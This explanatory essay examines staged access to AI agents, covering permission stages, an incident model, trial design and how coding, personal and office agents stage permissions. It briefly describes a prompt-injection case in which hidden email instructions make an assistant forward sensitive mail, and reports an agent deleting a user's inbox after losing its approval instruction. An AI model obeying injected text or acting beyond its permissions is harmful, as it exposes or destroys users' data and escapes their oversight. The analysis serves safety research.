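# Starting users of AI agents on low-risk tasks before wider automation: the case for staged access and the evidence on incidents

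## What staged access to an AI agent means

Staged access is a way of introducing people to AI agents, which are AI systems that act through software as well as write text. A new user begins with an agent that can do a few low-risk things, and its permissions widen later. Many agent products work roughly like this, and many official guides recommend it, mostly for safety. The argument is that a beginner's mistakes do little harm while the agent can do little, and that the beginner should have learned something by the time it can do more. It is unclear whether users do learn and have fewer accidents over their whole time with the agent, or have the same accidents a month later. No published trial appears to have compared the results of staged and immediate access.

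### How an agent acts

Researchers have not settled on one definition of an agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, gives a workable one: an AI system with tools that allow it to take actions. The tools may give the system access to files, email, payments or the commands that run a computer. A chatbot without tools can write a bad email, but a person would have to send it.

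Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes an agent's work as a loop in which the system plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes the task or needs a person's input. For example, a user might connect an assistant to a mailbox and ask it to arrange a meeting with a supplier. The assistant finds two proposed dates in the supplier's last message, checks the calendar and sees that both clash. It can then suggest a third date or go back to the user, and no script determines which. Anthropic divides such a system into four parts. The model, here a large language model, works out the next step. The harness is the set of standing instructions and guardrails around the model, such as a rule against writing to anyone outside the company. The tools are the functions the system can use, such as searching and sending, and the environment is the account and computer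 it runs on.

*Agent power* means what an agent can access and change, and how much of that it may do without asking permission. The same assistant can have very different amounts of it.

| Stage | What the assistant does | What is left to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Reads | Searches and summarises messages | Writing and sending every reply |
| Drafts | Also writes replies and saves them | Editing each draft and pressing send |
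| Sends | Also sends replies, after an approval prompt | Allowing or denying each message |
| Deletes unasked | Also sends and deletes with no prompt | Checking afterwards |

An *approval prompt* is a request for the user to allow or deny one action before the agent takes it. *Auto-approve* is a setting that lets the agent act without these prompts, as in the bottom row. *Overreach* is an action that goes beyond what the user asked for, such as when the user asks the agent to clear out old newsletters and it also deletes a folder of receipts.

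Staging is possible because a developer can hold an agent's power below its ability. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without user involvement, and treats it as a choice that stays open however capable the model is. The paper distinguishes autonomy from agency, the capacity to act, which depends heavily on the agent's tools. An agent with only a calculator has little agency but may run unwatched in the background all day, while an agent with dozens of tools may stop for feedback at every turn. Agent power includes both autonomy and agency, because a product can increase either one without changing the other.

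### An older idea: progressive disclosure

Interface designers had a related idea, *progressive disclosure*, decades before companies sold AI agents. It means showing the common functions first and the advanced ones on demand. For example, a phone camera opens with a shutter button and a zoom, and keeps the manual settings in a separate mode.

The first clear statement of the principle under that name seems to be an article in Byte (1982) about the Xerox Star, an office computer that Xerox had announced the year before. The Star had a couple of hundred adjustable properties but displayed only those that applied to the selected object, so a user who had selected a character saw typefaces and italics but nothing about page layout. The article calls this "hiding complexity until it is needed". In *The Xerox Star* (1989), several of the computer's designers acknowledged that the principle rests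 on assumptions about which settings people will seldom change. Apple's design goals for its Lisa computer, quoted in *Inventing the Lisa User Interface* (Perkins, 1997), included a similar aim called "gradual learning", with sophisticated features kept unobtrusive until the user needs them.

Like progressive disclosure, staged access introduces basic functions before advanced ones. But progressive disclosure lets everyone reach the advanced functions with a click from the first day, while staged access withholds them at first. A *promotion rule* determines when a user gets them. It can depend on elapsed time, the number of sessions, a test, a record of safe use, a payment, or the user's own choice. These rules reveal quite different things about a user. A test may measure skill, whereas a payment measures willingness to pay.

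*Progressive Disclosure*, a July 2026 article by the usability specialist Nielsen, describes a design technique that sorts tasks by how often people do them rather than people by skill. Most users learn enough to get their work done and then stop, so "Nobody graduates, because there's nothing to graduate from." Staged access, by contrast, assumes that users start at one level and graduate to another. A 1984 IBM experiment comes closer to it, since the researchers blocked a word processor's advanced functions for beginners. Nielsen adds that when software acts on the world, progressive disclosure governs actions and risk as well as information. Spending money, emailing a person and deleting files belong on the top layer, where the user must see them before they happen. A designer who considered only frequency might have hidden a rare action like deletion.

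Agent developers also use the phrase for a different technique, which saves space in a model's context (the text it works from). *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an agent that starts with the name and description of each skill file and loads the full instructions only when a task requires them. The technique controls what the agent reads and doesn't change its permissions.

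### What a product can stage

*LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in a ranked list of risks from the software security organisation OWASP, names three root causes of damage by agents: excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy. A product can limit each of these at first and relax the limits later, by controlling which tools and skills are on, which data and accounts the agent can reach, and which actions need approval.

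OWASP gives the example of an assistant that only needs to summarise incoming mail, but whose developer has chosen a plug-in that can also send messages. An attacker sends an email with hidden instructions (prompt injection) that make the assistant search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. To prevent this, OWASP suggests that the developer could choose a plug-in that only reads mail, log the assistant in to the mail service with read-only rights, or have the user review and send every message. These measures limit the assistant's tools, its account access and its ability to act without approval, and the attacker would need to get past all of them.

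Withholding a function and the right to use it is a firmer limit than adding a review step. An assistant with no send function and no right to send cannot send an email even if the user is inattentive, while a review step works only as well as the person reviewing. An assistant's account may also have more rights than its tools need. OWASP describes an extension that needs only to read a database but connects under an identity that can also change and delete records. An email assistant at the reading stage could have the same fault if its menu showed only reading functions but its account had full rights on the server. An agent with an open-ended tool, such as one that runs any command on a computer, may be able to delete mail even when the "delete" switch is off. OWASP therefore recommends narrow tools that do one thing.

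Approval comes in degrees, which Feng and colleagues define by the role left to the user. An *operator* writes the email and asks the agent for help. A *collaborator* shares the writing with the agent and can take over at any point. A *consultant* gives preferences and feedback while the agent plans. The agent contacts an *approver* only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential. An *observer* has an activity log and an emergency off-switch. Feng and colleagues leave open how an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential, and how to keep users from approving requests without checking them. Both problems matter for staging because many schemes treat an approval prompt as the safeguard that makes the next stage acceptable.

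A product's label for a stage may also differ from what the product does. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026. In one, the "Needs approval" setting did not always lead to a prompt, and the agent created an email draft after what appeared to be an automatic review by an AI model. Returning to a more restricted stage can also be difficult. Of the 21 research proposals for user-set permissions that they surveyed, only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission after granting it.

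Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that excessive agency, where an agent has too much power, rose from sixth place to third in OWASP's 2026 list. According to OWASP (2026), the new edition draws on research into thousands of real incidents, but the rise reflects practitioners' judgement that the threat has grown. The ranking does not measure how often incidents occur or show whether they involve beginners or experienced users.

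### The user, the agent and the product

A trial period tests the user, the agent or the product, depending on what is in doubt. Testing the user means checking whether this person can word a request clearly, spot a wrong draft and judge what to leave to the agent. Testing the agent means checking whether the model can do the job reliably for any competent user. Testing the product means checking whether the software around the model shows prompts when it should, enforces permissions and lets people undo a deletion.

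Doubts about the user and doubts about the agent call for different arrangements. If beginners are the problem, every beginner must start at the reading stage, however many others have passed through it safely. If the agent is the problem, one thorough test could serve everybody, but everybody would have to start again with a new model. Feng and colleagues propose something of the second kind, an "autonomy certificate" that an outside body would issue to a developer. It would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment, and a change in any of them could invalidate it. The certificate would not take account of the individual user's experience, whereas the advice to start people on low-risk tasks is mainly a claim about the user.

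In practice, the effects of the user, the model and the product are hard to separate, because they produce a single record. Suppose someone uses an email assistant at the drafting stage for two months and nothing goes wrong. The user may have become careful, the model may be good at drafting, the product may have caught the errors, or the mail may have contained nothing difficult. A rule that grants wider access after a clean record treats all of these cases alike.

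Anthropic concludes that the model, its user and the product around them together determine how independently an agent works in real use. These factors also change together, which makes their effects hard to separate. The longest stretches for which Anthropic's coding agent worked without stopping grew steadily longer in late 2025, with no jumps when new models came out, so better models cannot easily account for all of the growth. Anthropic suggests that heavy users came to trust the tool, that they gave it more ambitious tasks and that the product itself improved, but it could not measure these influences separately. The product's default settings also require new users to approve each action, so some of what looks like caution in beginners may result from those settings.

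This confusion can make staged access look more effective than it is. A person who gets full access in March may have a better model than a person who had full access in January. If the March user has fewer accidents, the better model may explain the whole difference, even though the March user also had two months of practice. A fair comparison requires both users to have the same model and product.

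### Fewer incidents, or the same ones later

An *incident* is an agent action that causes unwanted loss, disclosure, cost or disruption. Overreach often leads to an incident, but not always. For example, the user may be glad that the assistant archived advertising unasked. An incident can also happen without overreach, as when an assistant sends the wrong attachment exactly as instructed. Incidents occur in low-risk stages too, for example when a summary omits a payment reminder and the user incurs a late fee.

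*Exposure* is the amount of use at a given level of agent power, counted in sessions or actions. Comparisons that ignore it are nearly worthless. For example, people whose assistant can only read messages will lose fewer of them in the first month than people whose assistant can also delete them, even if nobody learns anything.

The informative comparison is between the first hundred full-power sessions of users who came up through the stages and the first hundred sessions of similar users who had full power from the start. If both groups have the same number of incidents, the result is *pure delay*, meaning that staging postponed incidents without reducing how many occur per session at full power. If the staged group has fewer, something carried over from the earlier stages. This is called *transfer*, the extent to which what a user learns at a limited stage lowers the incident rate at the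 next.

How much practice on low-risk tasks helps users later probably depends on the kind of incident. Someone who has corrected fifty drafts has seen how the assistant misreads vague requests, and may well word a request to send more carefully. That practice would hardly help against the hidden instructions in OWASP's example, which the user may never see. Withholding the send function does help against them, but only while it is withheld.

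Experience with low-risk tasks could even make users worse at supervising riskier ones if it leads to *overtrust*, which means relying on an agent more than its reliability in the task at hand warrants. After two months of good summaries, a user may wrongly take them as evidence that the agent handles deletion reliably, and check its work less than a nervous newcomer would.

The central question is whether staged users have fewer total incidents, including those in the limited stages, for the same amount of full-power use. They will only if what carries over from the limited stages prevents more incidents after promotion than those stages add before it. A plain count also gives an emptied mailbox the same weight as a clumsy reply, so severity has to be considered separately. Some users will never move up. They may well have fewer incidents permanently, but they will also go without the work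 a more powerful agent would have done for them.

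## Why staging might reduce incidents, and why it might only delay them

The usual case for staging is that it limits the initial risk until operators and users understand what the agent cannot do. Six national cyber security agencies recommend "progressive deployment" for this reason in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. Restricting access is enough to limit the initial risk, but users will understand the agent's limits only if they learn something during the restriction that remains true after it ends.

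### Four routes to fewer incidents

Staging could reduce incidents by limiting exposure while users are new, by teaching them skills that transfer to riskier tasks, by letting small early failures reveal the agent's limits, or by giving the developer time to improve the product. Only the skills and the lessons from early failures make users safer. Limiting new users' exposure just delays incidents, though the delay can be worthwhile if the product improves in the meantime.

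Reduced exposure is the most certain effect of staging, but it lasts the shortest time. If people learn to supervise an agent's deletions only by doing it, they will still be inexperienced when deletion is enabled and will make beginners' mistakes then.

The skills that might transfer include wording requests more carefully, reading the agent's work critically and recognising the jobs it does badly. Some of what carries over may also be in the agent's memory. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* suggests that when the user acts as a consultant, a "training period" may be necessary in which the agent learns more than the user. An assistant that has recorded that its user keeps every invoice could cause fewer incidents after promotion even if the user had learned nothing. However, what users learn about an AI system on one task may not apply to others. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User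 Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people who had seen an AI system do one task often could not predict how it would do on another.

Early failures change what the user expects of the agent. If the agent puts the wrong date in a draft, the user can correct it in a minute and now knows to check dates before letting the agent send anything. People do respond to failures they see, though perhaps only slightly. Anthis and colleagues showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams, with one, three or five errors among them. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward for success. Average bids were 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five.

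Users also need to find out when an agent has failed. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an AI adviser. Some advisers were always right and others always wrong. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation followed the accurate advisers 67% of the time and the inaccurate ones 21%. Without that feedback, the inaccurate advisers still persuaded people 48% of the time. Much of an agent's low-risk work gives no such feedback. For example, a user who never opens a message won't find out that the agent's summary left it out.

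Users may learn little even from failures they notice. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) separates three ways feedback about an AI system can fail: a person may not change their belief about the system, may change it too little, or may change it but rely on the system as before. Users may also apply what they learn to only one of the system's functions. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) found that missed alarms in training made people more watchful for missed alarms but no more ready to question the same aid's diagnoses.

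Staged access can reduce incidents because the product improves in the meantime, whatever the user does. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) argues that a staged approach lets systems improve through operational feedback while people oversee the high-risk cases. If the developer fixes a deletion bug in March, a user who gets the delete function in April never encounters it. This reduction comes from the later date, so someone who did not use the agent until April would benefit equally.

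Somebody also has to encounter the bug, which won't happen while every user is still at the reading stage. Approval prompts partly solve this problem. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system whose agents run scientific computing jobs, with a person approving every submission. The developers intend to use the failures and corrections they record as evidence for letting a class of actions, such as resubmitting a repaired job, go ahead unattended.

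### A worked example

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how far these effects can differ. Suppose that a new user with full access has 2 incidents per 100 sessions for the first 50 sessions, and 0.5 per 100 after that. A direct starter, who has full access from the first day, would average 1 incident in the first 50 sessions and 0.25 in the next 50, for a total of 1.25.

Staged users first do 50 harmless sessions at a limited stage. They then enter full power at a rate of 2 − 1.5t incidents per 100 sessions, where t is transfer, and after 50 sessions at that rate they settle at 0.5 per 100 like everyone else. Over their first 100 full-power sessions, their expected number of incidents is

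(2 − 1.5t) × 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.25 − 0.75t

Practice at the limited stage is worth as much as practice at full power if t = 1, and nothing if t = 0. If t is negative, the limited stage has left people worse at supervising the agent than newcomers are.

| Group | Rate on entering full power, per 100 sessions | Incidents in first 100 full-power sessions | Incidents in first 100 sessions of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|
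| Direct starters | 2 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Staged, t = 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Staged, t = 0 | 2 | 1.25 | 1.0 |
| Staged, t = −2/3 | 3 | 1.75 | 1.5 |

With full transfer, staging prevents 0.75 incidents per user, or 60% of a direct starter's total. With no transfer, both groups have 1.25 incidents per user, so staging only delays them. At t = −2/3, overtrust raises the entry rate to 3 per 100, and staged users have 0.5 more incidents each than direct starters.

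The last column shows why comparing incidents at the same calendar session can mislead. By session 100, staged users have done only 50 sessions at full power. With t = 0 they have had 1.0 incident against 1.25 for direct starters, an apparent reduction of 20% even though they learned nothing from the low-risk stage. This comparison can even hide harm. For any t between −1/3 and 0, staged users have fewer incidents than direct starters at session 100 but more after the same number of full-power sessions. Waiting longer does not correct the error. With t = 0 the gap is 1.0 incident at session 50 and 0.25 at session 100, and it stays at 0.25 because staged users remain 50 full-power sessions behind.

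If a company introduced staging in June and compared new users' first 100 sessions before and after the change, it would see the same misleading drop in incidents, and any improvement in the model over that period would add to the drop.

If the 50 sessions at the limited stage themselves cause 0.15 of an incident, t must exceed 0.2 before staging reduces the total. Product improvements favour staging. Suppose an update after session 50 cuts every full-power rate by a fifth. Direct starters, who have already done 50 sessions on the old version, have 1.2 incidents over their first 100. Staged users do all their full-power work on the new version. Even if they learned nothing from the limited stage (t = 0), they have 1.0 incidents over their first 100 full-power sessions, which is 0.2 fewer per user.

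### Objections and replies

The size of t depends largely on how closely the limited stage resembles what follows, and the two may not be much alike. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a paper on agents that run computer networks and IT systems, argues that the main damage at low levels of autonomy is wasted time, unsupported advice and misleading explanations, while at high levels it is unsafe changes, late reversals and actions that are hard to audit. A user who has spent two months catching unsupported advice has had no practice in stopping an unsafe change.

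Serious failures may also be hard to notice. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users about 23 kinds of agent failure. The more severe participants judged a failure to be, the less noticeable they expected it to be (a rank correlation of −0.61). Of the 17 people asked about agents that agree too readily, 15 had encountered one, but only 1 of the 14 asked about agents exposing sensitive information had known it to happen. Low-risk practice would probably give most users experience of an overly agreeable agent, but few would see one expose sensitive information.

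In February 2026, OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer, deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Yue had first tried the agent for weeks in a test inbox. In Yue's account, which Willison (2026) quotes on a blog, the instruction to suggest deletions and wait for approval had worked well on the "toy inbox". The real inbox was so large that the software condensed the agent's working text, and the agent lost the instruction. One case can't establish how often such failures happen, but it shows how the small scale that made a trial safe could also hide the fault.

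One reply is to make the early stages resemble the later ones in everything except consequences. For example, the agent could plan deletions across the full mailbox without permission to carry them out, so that users see bad deletions while they are still proposals. Promotion could also be separate for each type of action, as the developers of PegasusAI Studio intend, so that a good record in drafting doesn't count towards permission to delete.

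But one person's record is short. After fifty sessions without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as nearly 6 in 100 at the usual 95% confidence level, three times the newcomer's rate in the worked example. Records from thousands of users could show how reliable the agent is, but not whether a particular user would catch its errors.

Easy successes could push t below zero. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) reviews research in which people who learn about a risk from experience tend to act as if rare events were less likely than they are. The effect is strongest when experience is brief, because a small sample often contains no rare event. If a failure occurs in 2 out of 100 sessions, 36% of users would not encounter it in their first 50 sessions. If it occurs once in 1,000 sessions, 95% would not.

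Warnings may not make up for this. Hertwig and Wulff report that people give warnings more weight at the outset than after a run of safe experiences. A product that first warns users about deletion when it gives them wider access, after 50 sessions without incident, is therefore warning them at a worse time than a product that gives wider access and the same warning on the first day.

The rule for widening access can add to the problem. OpenClaw's documentation advises people to begin with as little access as the job allows and to widen it "as you gain confidence", which makes the user's own confidence the test for wider access. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that software practitioners tend to step back from oversight as their confidence in an agent grows, and *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes from earlier experiments that simple practice does not overcome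 complacency.

A reliable agent needs less oversight, however, so users who check it less are not always overtrusting it. Trust may also grow little during the limited stage because it is already high at the start. Jones and colleagues found that people relied heavily on AI advisers in the earliest conversations and became more sceptical only when they saw evidence of errors. If that holds for agents, users who skip the limited stage will bring the same overtrust to a more powerful agent, while those who go through it can at least lose that overtrust where mistakes do less harm. They will lose it there only if the agent fails and they notice. A developer could arrange this with exercises in which the agent's proposal is wrong and the user finds out at once.

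It is uncertain what people learn from such failures. Mittal and colleagues found that participants who had experienced a kind of failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than did those who thought it plausible but had never experienced it. The participants with experience were also more willing to delegate again. This could reflect competence or complacency, and the ratings alone cannot show which. As an example of competence, one participant had made a habit of reading through every change before saving it instead of trusting the agent's summary.

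What users learn may also go out of date between stages. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that offer access to their own models and found that none published enough for an outsider to verify that the model in service was the one in its safety documents. DeepSeek has used the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 but has replaced the model behind it more than once. Companies can also change the instructions, filters and tools around a model without changing its name.

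An improved AI system can still do harm if it makes errors in cases where it used to be reliable. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) gives the example of a doctor who learns over a year to trust an AI system's advice on elderly patients. An update might make the system more accurate overall but less accurate for those patients, whose cases the doctor no longer checks closely.

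The mix of failures seems to shift over time. Mittal and colleagues classified the agent failures that people described on Reddit between January 2025 and June 2026. The share of adherence failures, such as breaking an instruction, fell from 31% to 21%. Failures such as running on without progress made up a growing share, possibly because better agents had encouraged people to delegate larger jobs. These are shares of complaints, so they do not show how often agents failed. Still, someone who learned to supervise agents in early 2025 was watching for a problem that now makes up a smaller share of those complaints.

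This only partly counts against staging, because updates also make the experience of users who start with full access outdated. Habits such as keeping requests narrow, making backups and checking results should stay useful longer than knowledge of one model's quirks. A developer can also keep users on the same version while they move to wider access, or bring back approval prompts after a major update, with some loss of convenience.

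Impatient users may turn the limits off or move to a less restricted product while they still have a newcomer's habits. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), which covers building software by conversation with an AI model, suggests restricting an agent's freedom in high-risk tasks. It leaves to future studies whether developers would find ways around such measures.

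Suppose that t = 0.5 in the worked example, so that staged users have 0.875 incidents over their first 100 full-power sessions. Suppose also that users who leave choose a product with twice the incident rate and have 2.5 incidents. If 23% of users leave, the average across both groups returns to 1.25, which cancels the benefit of staging.

People have less reason to leave if the stages are short and the early tasks are useful in themselves. A product can also let impatient users skip ahead to full access with approval prompts, which keeps them within its safeguards. The people who leave may already know agents well and have the least to gain from staging, in which case the loss is smaller than calculated.

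### A comparison that would tell the cases apart

To test whether staging reduces incidents or only delays them, a developer could randomly assign users to staged or direct access and compare the number of incidents per full-power session. Random assignment matters because people who choose a cautious start are probably more careful anyway. The trial would follow each user through their first 100 full-power sessions, whenever those took place.

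Comparing only staged users with direct starters would not separate the effect of learning from the effect of waiting, since staged users get full access later and may have a better agent by then. A third group could wait without an agent for as long as the limited stage lasts, and then start with full access. Staged and waiting users would then have the same version of the agent, so the difference in their incident rates would show the effect of what staged users learned in the limited stage. The difference between waiting users and direct starters would show the effect of starting later.

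Everyone in the staged group should move up after a fixed number of sessions. Requiring a test or a clean record would hold back the clumsiest users, so the promoted ones would look well taught even if staging had taught them little. The researchers should also keep following people who switch off the limits, change products or give up, and count them in their original group. Otherwise the staged group would lose its impatient users, and the direct-start group might lose people who had suffered a bad loss. The second loss could come from what Hertwig and Wulff call the hot-stove effect, in which one extremely bad outcome stops a person from trying again.

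Users' own reports would be a poor way to count incidents. Only 36 of the 73 participants in Mittal and colleagues' study described a specific failure when asked to recall one. Users in the staged group who had learned to notice failures might also report more of them and so appear less safe. Reviewers could avoid this bias by examining activity logs without knowing which group each user was in. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) calls for long-term studies of whether users' trust converges on an agent's true reliability. The same trial could measure this by periodically asking people how often they expect the agent to fail, which might reveal overtrust before it led to an incident.

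The number of users needed depends on how rare incidents are. With the rates in the worked example and t = 0.5, about 120 users in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, if incidents occur independently. If incidents were ten times rarer, each group would need about 1,200 users, and still more if a few careless users had most of the incidents.

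## How products and official guidance stage agent power

In the trial described above, staged users would move to the next stage after a fixed number of sessions. Today's best-known agents have looser rules. Users of Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, can give the agent more power by changing a setting. Users of Dots, OpenAI's personal agents, got access by paying for an expensive plan or waiting for a wider release. None of these rules requires users to show skill first.

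### Coding agents

Claude Code works with the files and programs on a developer's computer. The user picks a permission mode, which determines what the agent may do without asking. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six. In Manual mode, the agent can only read without asking. "Accept edits" also lets it change files, while plan mode lets it explore and propose changes but not make them. A mode for scripts allows only pre-approved tools. "Bypass permissions" removes nearly all checks, and Anthropic recommends it only for isolated machines. In auto mode, a second AI model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user, an approach several products now offer.

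Until August 2026, new users of Claude Code started in Manual mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on individual and team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. The company said it made the change because users approved almost every prompt and because the reviewing model stopped more dangerous commands in Anthropic's tests than people did. By late November, Anthropic had made auto mode the default on every plan for people working in a terminal or the VS Code editor.

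A first-day user therefore has an agent that edits files and runs commands largely without asking. The reviewing model blocks some actions by default, including releasing to a live service, mass-deleting cloud storage and irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. Users see a notice about auto mode the first time they use it. Anthropic warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and recommends that users review high-stakes changes themselves. When a script runs Claude Code with nobody present, the session starts in Manual mode, and actions that need approval fail unless someone has arranged approval in advance.

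Anthropic released auto mode in stages. At first developers had to switch it on with a command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Anthropic extended it to the Pro plan in May, made it the default in August, and announced in October that most other Claude apps would follow. A staged release gives a company time to fix faults before most people encounter them, but it doesn't give someone who installs Claude Code today any practice in Manual mode. A training course, *3.3 Code modes and extras*, still advises learners to "Always start in Manual" and teaches them when to move up.

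Moving up to a more permissive mode takes very little effort. Pressing Shift+Tab cycles through the main modes, and auto mode starts without a confirmation. In Manual mode, the prompt for a command can also include the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode". Choosing it approves that command and stops most later prompts in the session. Because the option appears when a prompt has just interrupted the user's work, choosing it may reflect impatience as much as skill. Bypass mode takes more deliberate effort, because the user must first enable it with a startup option or a setting.

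Claude Code also reduces the agent's autonomy automatically. If the reviewing model blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and approval prompts return. Auto mode resumes as soon as the user approves one prompted action.

Users can also tell the agent its limits in conversation, for example not to publish anything until they have looked at it. Anthropic warns that such a limit can disappear when the software condenses a long conversation. OpenClaw lost Summer Yue's instruction in much the same way before it deleted her inbox. A rule in the settings file that forbids the action can't be lost this way.

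OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* described two separate controls in Codex in June 2026. A sandbox limits what the agent can reach, and an approval policy determines when it must ask the user. By default the agent can read files, edit them and run commands inside the project folder without asking. It needs approval to edit files elsewhere or to use the network. OpenAI's *Sandbox* presents this boundary as a way to spare users from confirming every low-risk command.

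Codex also bases its recommended starting point on whether the folder is under version control, which keeps earlier copies of files. If it is, Codex recommends the default above. Otherwise it recommends read-only access. In some set-ups, Codex stays read-only until the user marks the folder as trusted. These rules depend on where the agent works and are the same for every user. Version control should make incidents less severe because a bad edit is easier to undo, but it doesn't indicate whether the user will notice the bad edit.

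The next steps in Codex are network access and then full access, which removes both the sandbox and the prompts. Users can choose full access from a menu, but an organisation can remove that option. OpenAI does so in its own configuration, which permits only the read-only and project-folder modes.

OpenAI has already changed some of these steps. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026), a post on an independent blog, reports that by the end of August the company had removed a popular shortcut for running the agent without prompts and retired a policy under which the agent asked before running commands outside a trusted set. Another post, *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (2026), describes an August release that stopped the agent from using credentials in untrusted projects and made it easier to hand approvals to a reviewing model.

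Amazon's coding agent Kiro has a supervised mode and an autopilot mode. OpenClaw leaves more of the staging to its owner, since its documentation tells users to widen access as they gain confidence. *AI Agent Permissions & Approval Prompts*, a help page from the web-hosting company Bluehost, says that a well-configured OpenClaw set-up stops and asks before it issues a refund or messages every customer, so the safeguard depends on a beginner configuring it well.

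### Personal and office agents

Dots are assistants that keep working between conversations, for example by watching an internet bill and looking for a better deal when the price rises. When OpenAI launched them in September 2026, individuals needed a Pro subscription, which starts at $100 a month (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). OpenAI tested Dots with some subscribers to the $20 Plus plan in November and opened them to all Plus subscribers on 2 December.

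Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Ortiz (2026, *Dots opens up*) that OpenAI initially limited the release of Dots because they needed a lot of computing and because a limited release would help OpenAI and its users learn how people use them. The second reason resembles the case for staging. But OpenAI attributed the December expansion to more efficient models, and Forlini (2026) presented it in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* as a move against Meta's rival agent.

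In September a complete beginner could pay for Pro and have a Dot the same day, while an experienced user on the cheaper plan had to wait. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* explains that Dots are on by default on ChatGPT Enterprise. Dots do ask for approval before some consequential steps. US subscribers approve purchases through ChatGPT Wallet, and in one of OpenAI's examples a Dot notices a price drop and starts a refund request "once you approve".

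OpenAI released ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer tasks, in a similar order. Pro, Enterprise and education customers got access in July, before Plus and Business customers (OpenAI, 2026).

Office agents more often distinguish reading from writing. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, agents that staff build in ChatGPT need human approval by default for any action that writes, but the builder can change this. The builder can also narrow an action, such as by allowing email only to addresses at one company. These limits don't filter search results. A builder can stop the agent from searching for the word "confidential", but another permitted search may still return an email containing it. Mistral AI's *Safety and approvals* describes a similar rule for its agent, Work, which asks before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside system.

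A single product can also have very different rules in different modes. When Michael and Roesner tested ChatGPT in May and June 2026, its ordinary chat mode required approval for every action that a permission covered, and they found no way to approve actions in advance. Its agent mode, which worked in a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser and opened Gmail freely. Someone who had spent weeks approving emails one at a time could have lost that check by switching modes. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* now describes settings for when ChatGPT may read from a connected account or act in it.

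### What the promotion rules measure

| Product | A new user gets | A further step | What brings the further step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Most actions without prompts, with some blocked | Almost no checks | The user's choice |
| Codex | Free action in the project folder, prompts beyond it | Network access, then full access | The user's choice |
| Dots | Ongoing tasks, with approval for purchases | An email address for each Dot | A planned OpenAI release |
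| ChatGPT workspace agents | Reading, with approval for writing | Writing without approval | The builder's choice |
| OpenClaw | The access its owner sets up | Wider access | The owner's confidence |

None of these steps requires a test, a minimum number of sessions or a record of safe use. Two of them don't depend on the person using the agent. For example, the first agent an employee ever uses may be one whose builder has already turned off approval for sending email.

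The products' own records provide limited evidence about staging because people who turn off prompts may be more skilled than those who keep them, or just more impatient, and we can't tell which from their settings.

Michael and Roesner's survey sorts 21 research systems by how users state their permissions, how the software turns these into rules and how it enforces them. It has no category for a user's experience or tested skill. Twelve of the systems reduce the effort of stating permissions, and five of those predict the rules from the request or its context without asking the user anything.

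Another system predicts permissions from a limited set of the user's earlier decisions, which comes close to giving an agent more autonomy based on its track record. This is risky because past approvals are evidence of good judgement only if the user read the requests. A user who approved everything without looking would train such a system to stop requesting approval. Two of the surveyed designs update their rules from the user's choices but give the user no way to prevent or reverse the update.

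Commercial agents were better at letting users withdraw permissions, though with gaps. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, users could not withdraw a session's permission to read or delete files in a folder. A new session started without the permission, but reopening the old one restored it. The only lasting remedies Michael and Roesner found were operating-system controls, where available, and uninstalling the app. A scheme that relies on reducing an agent's access after an incident would fail in such a product.

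### What the six agencies advise

Official guidance is more cautious than these defaults. The Australian Signals Directorate published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* in May 2026 with two US agencies and one each from Canada, New Zealand and the UK. It addresses government, critical infrastructure and industry.

The section on progressive deployment gives one reason for it, that limits contain the risk until people understand the agent, and three recommendations. Organisations should increase an agent's access and autonomy in phases, if necessary by confining it to a sandbox or a restricted set of functions. They should maintain human oversight and understanding as the agent becomes more independent. They should also evaluate it continuously to decide when to widen its scope and when to roll back its autonomy and access after failures.

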